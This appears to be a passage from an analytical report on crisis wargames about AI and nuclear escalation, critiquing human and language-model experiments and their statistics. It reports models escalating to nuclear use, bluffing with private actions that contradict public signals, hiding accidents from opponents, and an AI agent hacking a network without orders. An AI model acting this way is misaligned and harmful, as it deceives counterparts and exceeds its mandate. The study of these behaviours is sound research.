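In early 2023, CSIS held two exercises to find out whether information about a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, which had a defence treaty with a small country, Orange State. Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, was in a maritime dispute with Orange State. Purple State's moves followed a hidden script that escalated the crisis whatever the players did.

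The organisers split the players at random into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green State's aims, but different intelligence about Purple State's AI. One group learnt what AI capabilities Purple State had and that the two sides were evenly matched. The other knew that Purple State had AI, but not how its leaders and forces used it.

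In round one, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which listed diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures at six levels of severity each. In round two, Purple State fired cruise missiles at two bases in Orange State, killing up to 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State advisers. In round three, Purple State attacked Green State itself, including early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players then chose military responses and named the part of Purple State's command network they wanted to hit. They also rated the nuclear risk of their choices from 1 to 6.

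| Measure | AI known | AI unknown | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of response, round one | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Average severity, round one | Similar | Similar | No |
| Preferred target | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds two and three | Similar | Similar | No |
| Military response, round three | Limited strikes | More forceful strikes, without nuclear weapons | Yes |

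The players' discussions suggest a reason for the difference in round three. Those who knew about Purple State's AI thought they were signaling to both its leaders and its algorithms, and they wanted to leave a way out. The others argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using a stronger strike to make up for what they didn't know. CSIS sees this as a possible new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests its rival's capabilities to reduce uncertainty.

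The same behaviour may have appeared in round one. Players chose level 3 measures 36 per cent of the time when the AI was known and 60 per cent when it was unknown. They chose the mildest measures more often when it was known (10 choices against 4). The difference at level 3 would just pass the usual significance test if every choice were independent, but the choices were not, because each player made three after talking to the others. Level 3 is also only one of six levels that could have shown a difference.

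The experiment provides little evidence on whether AI is inherently escalatory, because Purple State had AI in both versions. CSIS interprets the results as evidence that it is not, but testing this would require a group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS proposes for future games. The two groups differed in what they knew, and the only significant result is that the less informed group used more force. Knowledge alone may not explain this, since the informed group was also reassured to learn that the two sides were equal. A group that knew its rival was far ahead might have been the most aggressive.

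The nonsignificant results are also weak evidence that nothing changed. With 14 or 15 players per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, according to the sample-size formula. On the six-point scale, that might be an average of 4.5 instead of 3.0. Players who talk together also aren't independent. If each exercise had two rooms, the 29 players took part in only four conversations. With an intracluster correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as seven independent people.

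This also weakens the significant result, because one persuasive speaker could have moved a whole room towards a stronger strike. CSIS also made at least six comparisons, which would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive if they were independent. The finding about unknown AI is worth testing in a larger game, but the evidence is too weak to guide policy.

Players in both groups recognised that Purple State's AI might misread extra surveillance flights. They sent the flights anyway because they needed the information, and hoped that direct contact between the governments would prevent a misunderstanding. CSIS adds that an algorithm would probably not infer an imminent war from such flights, because wars are rare in its data. But as in the running example, the same signal means far more in a crisis than in peacetime, so this argument is least reassuring during a crisis, when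 a misreading matters most.

Some players in the group with unknown AI also worried that attacking Purple State's communications would leave its algorithms with old data and make their advice worse. The game couldn't show whether they were right, because the script determined what Purple State did next. A designer could build this into a scenario by raising the rival's estimate of the threat each time the players cut one of its communications links.

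### Confidence and fear in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested three predictions about new technology. The first is that leaders who fear a weakness in their own nuclear command may strike before an enemy can use it. The second is that the same uncertainty may make them cautious. The third is that the main danger may come from leaders who are confident they have found a way to disarm the enemy.

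The organisers ran the experiment with 580 players in 115 teams at eleven venues, including the US Naval War College, sites in Norway and Thailand, and an online platform. About 71 per cent of players were American, and 56 per cent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. The teams played the International Crisis Wargame, a one-sided game in which no opponent or umpire responds to them. Each team played the cabinet of Our State, whose neighbour, Other State, has equal forces. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades Our State and considers using nuclear weapons first.

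Every team received two handouts. One stated whether Our State had an exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command network and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. The other stated whether Our State's own network had the same weakness. Both handouts described such an attack in nearly identical words, as having a high probability of success and an unknown duration, so a team told it had both the exploit and the weakness had no more reason to trust its exploit than to fear its weakness.

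Teams chose from sixteen actions and described their plan in writing, then each player answered a survey. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
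| Weakness only | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |

If the teams were spread evenly over the four versions, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of that would be roughly 1 in 700. The difference in nuclear alerts is much less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in six.

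Fear of the weakness appeared to make players more cautious about nuclear weapons, contrary to what many scholars had predicted. In the second scenario, teams with only the weakness were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. On these teams, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of the weakness in its written plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

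Several players said they held back because a broken command network could also spoil their own first strike. That could explain the apparent conflict with the waiting rule, in which exposed forces lowered the threshold for striking from 0.6 to 0.4. If being struck first is again worth −150 but the value of striking first falls from −60 to −120, the threshold rises to 120/150, or 0.8. An exploit lowers the threshold because it makes striking first look less harmful to the attacker.

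The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That may be too harsh on teams that were relying on a briefing that promised a high probability of success. Teams without the exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. Their handout said that they had no access to Other State's network, but in the second scenario just over 30 per cent of them included such an attack in their plans, often as the central element, with only their own assumptions about the weapon to go on. Players also tended to see the exploit as covert and less escalatory than other attacks, even though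 the handout warned that the enemy might eventually trace it.

The weakness did lead some teams to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons to lower commanders, or to plan to automate it, so that they could still retaliate. One team, which had both the exploit and the weakness, told commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. If an AI agent had broken into that network without orders, as one did at the ports in the running example, commanders following this rule would have launched nuclear weapons at a government that had not ordered the attack. Schneider and colleagues rank this danger second to overconfidence, but it may be the greater danger in a crisis with uncertain attribution.

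None of the handouts mentioned AI, so the results apply to it only by analogy. The closest AI equivalent of the exploit is software that claims to have found all of a rival's mobile missiles. In a game, a screen reading "eight of eight launchers located" might do more to encourage a first strike than a warning that the players' own network is compromised. The caution of the teams with a weakness applies less well to AI, because the organisers had told those teams about the weakness. Leaders who don't know that their warning software has been wrong would not have that reason to hesitate.

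The design may also exaggerate the effects. The organisers made the exploit stronger than any real one is likely to be, because they expected cyber weapons to make little difference and wanted to give them every chance to show an effect. They acknowledge that such an attack would be possible only against a highly centralised network with few backups. The game also had no opponent, so an attack on Other State's nuclear command had no consequences within it. A team that had to watch Other State respond to a sudden loss of contact with its missiles might have used the exploit less readily the next time.

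### A weapon that may misfire

In the Taiwan game by Lamparth and colleagues, the players' own side has the AI. Chinese militia boats crowd the American warships, and the crews can no longer keep up. The AI is a new defence system that distinguishes friend from foe, ranks targets and can fire on its own. When it fires on its own, the ships fight 25 to 30 per cent more effectively. The version published as a conference paper has 107 players instead of 214.

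Two of the treatments vary this system's accuracy and its crew's training. In tests, the system assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 per cent of the time or 95 to 99 per cent. Its crew had either basic training or extensive training, including in stressful conditions. The third treatment varies China's response after the system has killed Chinese militiamen. Either China declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and moves to control the airspace, or the militia boats withdraw and Beijing calls for calm.

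Only China's behaviour changed what the human teams recommended, which is hardly surprising because the two versions of that behaviour describe very different threats. The system's accuracy had no significant effect, which is more surprising because the less accurate version is wrong in 15 to 30 per cent of cases and the more accurate one in only 1 to 5 per cent.

The small number of teams is probably part of the explanation. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to let the system fire on its own, 24 teams at each level are enough to reliably detect a difference of 30 against 70 per cent, but not one much smaller. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the adviser's testing changed the cadets' behaviour by only about four percentage points. A crisis game would need about 630 teams at each level to detect a difference that small.

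The players may also have expected the system to make a mistake in either version. The misfire comes after three days and hundreds of incidents. Over 300 incidents, the more accurate system would make 3 to 15 wrong assessments and the less accurate one 45 to 90. Not every wrong assessment leads to a shot, but even the more accurate system would make enough of them to worry a cautious adviser. Organisers could test this explanation by asking players, before they decide, how many mistakes they expect in the next three days.

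"Accuracy" is also vague, as it was for State A's warning system. "95 per cent accurate" could mean that the system rarely fires at a fishing boat or that it rarely misses an attacker. The second matters more because the president's first priority is protecting American lives. Two players could therefore use the same figure to support opposite recommendations.

Human teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move were also more likely to do so in the second (94 per cent, compared with 65 per cent of teams that started with de-escalatory actions). Both figures are high partly because the scoring counts so many actions as aggressive. But if teams differ this much before the misfire, a few cautious teams that happen to be assigned to one version of the game can hide a real effect or create a false one.

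### How simulated teams differed

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same briefings to three OpenAI language models. In each game, a single model wrote an entire team's conversation and then the team's choices, and they ran 80 games for each set-up. The treatments mostly had the same effects on the models as on the human teams. All three models' choices varied with China's behaviour but not with the system's accuracy, though GPT-3.5's also varied with the crew's training.

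| Team | Actions chosen about as often as by human teams, out of 21 | Aggressive in move two after de-escalatory actions in move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, matched the human players on the most actions. But that count gives every action equal weight, and GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire on its own. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired more often, although avoiding escalation was one of those priorities. It may have given the most weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. To judge whether a model can stand in for human players, a designer therefore has to compare its choices with theirs on the few actions that could start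 a war.

The simulated players' conversations resembled those of humans much less than their choices did. They made short statements, seldom disagreed and rarely responded to one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players should disagree more did not help. Even a team of "strict pacifists" made statistically the same choices as a team of "aggressive sociopaths". In the cyber game, by contrast, a human player who had pushed for nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" by the rest of the team. A simulation without such conflicts leaves out one way real groups avoid war.

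Longer simulated dialogue also led the models to choose more aggressive actions and more actions in total. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams in aggressiveness but further from them in number of actions. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a similar difference in another Taiwan game, where an AI security council addressed nearly every angle of the crisis while the human council made a few large decisions. A real government has limited staff and ships, so it may be unable to carry out a long list of sensible measures.

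Whether differences among players are a problem depends on the purpose of the game. An article in War on the Rocks points out that players' backgrounds differ in ways no experiment can fully control, and that repeating games to average out these differences is expensive. Another article in War on the Rocks treats the differences as the data, because players bring habits and beliefs from their careers that might never come up in an interview. A designer measuring the average effect of a confidence score would treat the differences as noise, but would need them to find out why one cabinet telephones the enemy and another doesn't.

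GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, so the figures above describe them better than they describe language models in general. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests more recent models in simulated nuclear crises.

### Games in which people receive AI advice

None of the three experiments gave players advice from an AI. A crisis game in which only some teams receive such advice would be closer to the running example, but published results from one are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. Unpublished results may exist in government files.

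Rautenbach's 2025 commentary proposed this comparison but reported no results. His doctoral research at the University of Leicester uses experimental wargames to study how AI decision support affects people in nuclear crises, according to his European Leadership Network profile. The organisers of Wolfe's November 2025 Arctic game tested the AI adversary and stated that they did not evaluate the decisions of the NATO defence attachés who played against it.

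Schneider's group at the Hoover Institution has run further games about AI weapons. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by the Vox journalist Joshua Keating, describes one from autumn 2025 in which congressional staffers and China specialists in Washington played Chinese military leaders. An AI-enabled defence system drives that crisis too, but this time it belongs to the other side. Such a game could show whether people believe a rival who blames a machine for an attack, which the earlier game could not because nobody played China. Keating's article is a participant's account and does not compare the versions. The Hoover Institution also held a public panel on AI in US–China crises that October, but its announcement reports no experimental results. If the group publishes its data, other researchers may be able to check them through the archive of game designs and data that the Hoover Institution's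 *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* maintains for that purpose.

The best evidence on AI advice still comes from the aircraft experiments, which involved no crisis. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. The cadets also changed their answers less often, in 6.5 per cent of trials compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. The paper's descriptive table gives rates about twice as high, 14 and 23 per cent, so the ratio between the groups is more dependable than the rates themselves. Applying even the ratio to a cabinet would be risky, because the cadets were defending personal judgements about wing shapes on a ten-second task, whereas a minister who rejects a warning may have to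 persuade four colleagues and accept the blame if the warning was right.

### What the experiments changed

| Experiment | What varied | What players were unsure about | What players could take as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Knowledge of a rival's AI | How the rival uses AI | Reports of the rival's attacks |
| Schneider and colleagues | An exploit and a weakness in nuclear command | How long a cyberattack would work | Whether the exploit and weakness exist |
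| Lamparth and colleagues | A weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and China's posture | Whether the weapon will make a mistake | That the weapon has misfired, once it has |

The last column shows why none of these experiments tests a machine's misperception. Players had to judge a rival's intentions or a weapon's prospects, but the organisers' reports of what had already happened were correct, so trusting them did players no harm. In the running example, the same trust leads State A to treat frightened launcher crews as attackers.

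The three designs would need only small changes to include a false report. In half of the sessions of the CSIS game, the script could have Purple State's software mistake the extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, leading Purple State to put its bombers on alert. In the other half, Purple State would put its bombers on alert because it planned to attack. Players would see only the alert and have to decide which explanation to believe.

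The organisers of the game by Schneider and colleagues could make some handouts false. A team might then plan air strikes around an exploit that Other State has already discovered and closed, or delegate nuclear authority because its software has reported a weakness that doesn't exist. Teams could request a test of the exploit or a second opinion on the weakness, though either would take time, and the organisers could record how many teams did so.

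The game by Lamparth and colleagues skips the moment of misperception. One move ends with the advisers' recommendation, and the next begins after fishermen have been killed. An extra move could put players on the bridge of the destroyer, where the screen labels an approaching boat "hostile" and they have thirty seconds to let the system fire or stop it. The boat would carry fishermen in some games and a missile in others.

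## What language models do when they play

The largest of the human experiments required 115 teams and eleven venues. League and Dawson point out that language models can play hundreds of games within hours. A designer who uses them can therefore easily find enough teams, but it is much less clear what the models' games are evidence of.

### How a model takes part

A program sends the model a prompt with its role ("You are the leader of State B"), a briefing, a list of available actions and a record of earlier turns. The model replies with its reasoning and an action. The program works out the results of both sides' actions and adds them to the next prompt. The model's memory of the game is limited to what the prompt contains, so an organiser can decide exactly what each player remembers, which is impossible with people.

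Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, which Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight nations, each with its own background. Every turn, the model wrote up to 250 words of reasoning for each nation and picked up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear launch. A separate model acted as umpire and described the consequences. Each game began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

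"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Newer models are far more capable than these five, but many later experiments use a similar set-up.

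The scoring needs as much care as the prompt. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a partial replication, scores actions from −2, for steps such as opening peace negotiations, to 60, for nuclear escalation. If an organiser adds these scores up, thirty offers of peace talks cancel out one nuclear strike.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a small army, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a very large army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

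In each turn, both models complete three steps without seeing each other's answers. They assess the situation and how far they can trust the opponent, forecast the opponent's action, and then announce a public signal and choose a private action. The action can differ from the signal, so researchers can measure bluffing. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

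The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital. Each has a value between −95 and 1,000 that is hidden from the models. Payne counts a threshold as crossed when an action reaches a certain value. The table gives percentages of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | All 21 games |
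|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% (both sides in 95%) |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three occurrences |

The label "tactical nuclear use" is misleading because it covers every action valued at 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats. A model that jumps from conventional war to threatening cities therefore counts as having used tactical weapons. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be somewhat below 95 per cent.

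Accidents also raise the figures. When a model chooses a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened this way, after it had chosen actions worth 725 and 950. Gemini chose its strategic war deliberately, in the fourth turn of a game. The table counts GPT-5.2's accidental wars, so the other rows presumably include accidents too.

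In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an action had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. In the port example, once its contractor confesses, State B's government also has to choose whether to tell the other side. Payne could rerun the games with an independent report confirming each accident to see whether opponents respond more mildly.

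No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make concessions harder for models to learn than escalation. But the game's rules also discourage concessions. In each turn, the side with the higher-valued action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that falls five points behind loses the game. The only benefit of a concession is lighter military losses.

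However, the rules do not fully explain how the models play. In a scenario about allies' trust, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini, under the same rules, reached threats against cities within 16 turns.

### A deadline, or the story around it

GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six of them.

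The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. One included a warning that failure to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction". In another, the enemy planned to overthrow the government, and the briefing told leaders to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. A cleaner test would play each story both with and without a deadline.

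*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Four models each played a conflict game 20 times under each of four conditions. War broke out in 65 per cent of the baseline games and in all 80 games with a known length of ten periods. This supports Payne's interpretation, because a known end point removes the threat of later retaliation. Adding players raised the share of games with war to 81.3 per cent, while allowing players to communicate lowered it to 42.5 per cent.

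The choice of model mattered about as much as these conditions. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 per cent of its games, compared with about 64 per cent for the other three models together. Yet its successor, GPT-5.2, was the most passive player in Payne's open-ended games. Either the newer version behaves differently or the same family of models can be much more aggressive in some games than in others.

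In both studies, a deadline is a limit on the number of turns. It gives the model the game's end point but doesn't make the model answer faster, so neither study shows what happens when State A's cabinet has 11 minutes instead of 21.

### Ways out of the crisis

In September 2026, War on the Rocks published a small experiment with a very different outcome. League and Dawson had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves in their own words. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models started using nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms.

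League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of a game's objectives rather than a disposition of their own. They explain that their runs cannot establish this, because they played each set-up only a few times and cannot tell whether the lack of a menu or the lack of goals made their game calmer than Payne's.

The comparison between Red with and without the objective avoids the second problem, but chance could still explain the difference. Suppose there were three runs of each, and nuclear weapons were used in all three runs with the objective and in none without it. If the objective had no effect, a split this complete, in one direction or the other, would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

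Even if a model's objectives affect how it plays, the model could still be disposed to escalate. An instruction to "settle the dispute on your terms" doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and a player could follow it by negotiating for years. If a model turns to nuclear weapons instead, its training may well be part of the reason.

### Are these games wargames?

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a method for studying how people think in a conflict, valuable partly for the players' reasons and the way a group reaches its decision. A game between models produces data about models, but they expect people to control any nuclear war in the near future.

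They also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic works of nuclear strategy analyse resolve and threats, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use. A model that learns from these texts will have seen many arguments for escalating and few for stopping. They therefore ask strategists to remember that future models will learn from their own writing. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, also suspects the training data. According to The Decoder, she said that the AI is "always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons, but added that her team doesn't really know why.

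Some evidence fits this explanation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites the experiment with the nations Alpha and Beta, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese texts about nuclear weapons differ from English ones, but developers may also have trained the models' answers less thoroughly in one of the languages.

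Other evidence suggests that training texts only partly explain how models play. Payne proposes that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline made defeat certain. Panda and Reddie mistakenly credit him with nearly the opposite hypothesis, that RLHF makes models more inclined to escalate. Rivera's result is consistent with Payne's proposal, since the model without RLHF escalated most. The texts may push a model towards escalation while later training restrains it. Payne notes that outsiders cannot prove this because they have no access to the details of the training.

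League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. But they expect officials to make decisions with AI systems, so they want to know what the systems would advise and how officials would use the advice. They propose widening the definition of wargaming from the study of human thinking to the study of any decision-maker's thinking.

Cohen remains unconvinced, because a model has no grudge against the organiser, doesn't forget things as people do, and may not keep a secret when told to. These are good reasons not to let a model stand in for a general, but they count much less against studying a model that will advise one.

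Organisers should let State A's software play if they want to know whether it would recommend a strike, but they need human players to find out whether State A's cabinet would follow the recommendation. Even the software may behave differently in a game than in ordinary use. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to say whether to launch when asked directly, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An official who asks a model directly may therefore get a refusal even if the model chose to launch in the game.

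### Why a thousand runs do not remove a bias

League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale. With the thumb there, weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight. In an invented example, human officials would use nuclear weapons in 10 per cent of crises of a certain kind, and a model does so in 40 per cent. The table shows the typical range of the measured rate.

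| Runs of the model | Typical range of the measured rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10–70% |
| 100 | 30–50% |
| 1,000 | 37–43% |

More runs bring the result closer to the model's own 40 per cent, not to the officials' 10 per cent. After ten runs, the organisers at least know that their estimate is very uncertain, but after a thousand they may report 40 per cent with great confidence.

Adding other models helps only if they err in different directions, and models trained on many of the same texts may share the same bias. To find that bias, the organisers need to compare the models' choices with an outside source, such as the choices of the 214 experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study.

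The runs should also cover more than one wording of the crisis prompt, because rewording it can change a model's decisions, according to earlier work cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The benchmark shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Fifty runs of each of twenty wordings would therefore be more informative than a thousand runs of one.

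### A test of the three explanations

An experiment could separate the effects of training texts, objectives and menus by varying all three independently. The organisers would start with a model whose weights are public, so that they could train it further. They would train one copy on texts about how crises and wars ended, and another on the same amount of unrelated text. Red would either set its own objectives or be told to settle the dispute on its terms. The models would either describe their moves freely or choose them from a menu.

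This makes eight versions, with 100 runs each. The story, the memory and the umpire would stay the same. The menu would offer as many steps down as up, in random order, and people who don't know the version would classify the free moves. An invented result shows how to read the outcome:

| Red's objective | Moves | Nuclear use, unrelated texts | Nuclear use, texts on ending crises |
|---|---|---|---|
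| Its own agenda | Free | 5% | 4% |
| Its own agenda | Menu | 15% | 12% |
| Settle on its terms | Free | 60% | 35% |
| Settle on its terms | Menu | 80% | 45% |

On average, the objective raises nuclear use by 46 percentage points and the menu raises it by 12, while the texts on ending crises lower it by 16. In this case League and Dawson would be mostly right, but Panda and Reddie would be partly right too. The texts lower nuclear use by 25 to 35 points when Red has to win, but make almost no difference when it sets its own agenda.

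Training a model on a few thousand extra texts differs from training it on different texts from the start, so a small effect would not refute Panda and Reddie. The result would apply only to the model tested, and the organisers would need to repeat the experiment with several others. To explain Payne's results in particular, they should add a fourth factor, his rule that the higher action gains territory.

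### When model play supports policy advice

In December 2023 the National Security Institute at George Mason University gave the same Taiwan crisis to two committees. Nine people played American deputy secretaries and other senior officials in one, and GPT-4 played all nine roles in the other. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

The human players were more aggressive than GPT-4. They authorised lethal force to reach a stranded American destroyer, ordered naval escorts for merchant ships and threatened to cut a large Chinese bank off from international payments. GPT-4 recommended diplomacy, better cyber defences and narrow sanctions. China backed down in the game against the human players, but in the game against GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that belong to Taiwan.

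This game is weak evidence that firmness deters China or that AI advice is dangerously soft. The institute suggests that the human committee's signals influenced the China team, but it also cautions that this was a single game, that the China players were Americans, and that the organisers had not fully separated them from the human committee's discussions. That committee had decided not to use force to defend the two island groups. If the China players overheard this, they gave up the islands knowing that nobody would fight for them, and firmness explains little of their decision.

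The institute therefore recommends more and better-controlled games, and sees a use for AI in suggesting measures that people overlook, such as evacuation plans. GPT-4 was more restrained than people in this game, even though it was among the models that escalated in Rivera's experiment.

In the institute's Arctic game, which Wolfe evaluates, the AI played Russia. The designers supplied a model of Russian behaviour with weights for strategic priorities, the influence of institutions and limits on escalation. One finding is that an AI can keep up pressure on human decision-makers. That makes it a useful training opponent, but the game doesn't show that Russia would act the same way, because the designers chose the weights.

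In October 2025, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, held an exercise with 15 people on nuclear war over Taiwan. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes follow-up simulations in which a single model, GPT-5.1, controlled both the United States and China. The prompt contained Keay and Peters' analytical framework and material from the exercise. They ran a baseline and three variants, with 100 runs of each.

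In the baseline, the United States won 21 per cent of the runs and China won 32 per cent. When the United States had more theatre nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in the region), it won 35 per cent and China won 19 per cent. China's rate of first nuclear use also fell, from about 15 to 10 per cent. Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs a larger and more varied arsenal of theatre nuclear weapons and should consider using them first.

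Some of these conclusions are weak even if one accepts the simulation. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 15 and 10 per cent more than one time in four, so the claim that the extra weapons deterred Chinese nuclear use has little support. When the United States used nuclear weapons first, it won about a quarter of the runs, hardly more than in the baseline, but the share ending in an all-out nuclear exchange rose from 2 to 13.7 per cent. A hundred runs cannot produce 13.7 per cent, and Keay and Peters do not explain the figure. They also describe the United States as "roughly 50 percent less likely to win than China" in the baseline, but the US figure of 21 per cent is only about a third less than China's 32 per cent.

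The paper also recommends that Washington consider pre-delegated targeting policies. Targeting policies varied at random between runs, but the paper reports no comparison of runs with and without pre-delegation.

A deeper problem with the design is that Keay and Peters chose a single model to keep the simulation faithful to their theory, then used the results to support that theory. Their own choice therefore biased the test in the theory's favour. Because one model plays both governments, neither can really misjudge the other or be surprised by it, which removes much of what makes a nuclear crisis dangerous. Keay and Peters could check how much the results depend on the prompt by giving GPT-5.1 a rival theory, in which theatre weapons tempt both sides to strike early, and repeating the 400 runs.

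## What these games can and cannot show about crisis stability

Keay and Peters used 400 simulated crises to give advice on the American nuclear arsenal. People draw equally large conclusions from games with human players, often after a single game. One game is enough to support some conclusions, while others require dozens, but no number of games can establish how likely a war is.

### From one game to many

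A single game can show that a decision is possible, but not how common it would be. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, one of the 115 teams told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command network. This shows that a group of capable people can persuade themselves to give such an order, and a defence ministry can then check whether its own plans contain anything similar. A game can also expose a misunderstanding, such as a minister reading "84 per cent" as the chance of an attack, or a missing procedure, such as nobody in a cabinet knowing who may telephone the other capital.

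Repeated games with random assignment can show that a change in the scenario changes choices. The direction of such an effect may hold for real governments even if the players are far too aggressive, because they are too aggressive in both versions. The size of the effect probably won't hold. In an invented example, real leaders would strike in 2 per cent of crises without a confidence score on the screen and in 4 per cent with one, while players strike in 33 per cent without the score and 50 per cent with it. The score roughly doubles the odds of a strike in both groups, but it raises the strike rate by 17 percentage points among players and only 2 among leaders. If the players were so aggressive that 95 per cent struck without the score, doubling the odds would add just over two points, and the organisers would probably miss the effect.

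Estimating the probability of war from game results would require knowing how often each kind of crisis occurs and how far leaders differ from players. Panda and Reddie speak of a "0-n problem", because there have been no nuclear wars between states to compare the games with. The rates of nuclear use in games can also be implausibly high. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports on 425 online games in which three invented countries compete for territory and resources, and its figures imply that at least one player used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of them. That rate is not a forecast, because the players were trying to win on points.

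### Twenty quiet games

A low rate is just as easy to misread. Suppose that organisers run a crisis game 20 times, with different players each time, and every game ends without nuclear use. If the true rate of nuclear use under those conditions is r, the probability of 20 such games in a row is (1 − r)^20. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

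r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the true rate could be almost 14 per cent, or about one game in seven.

| Independent games, none with nuclear use | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
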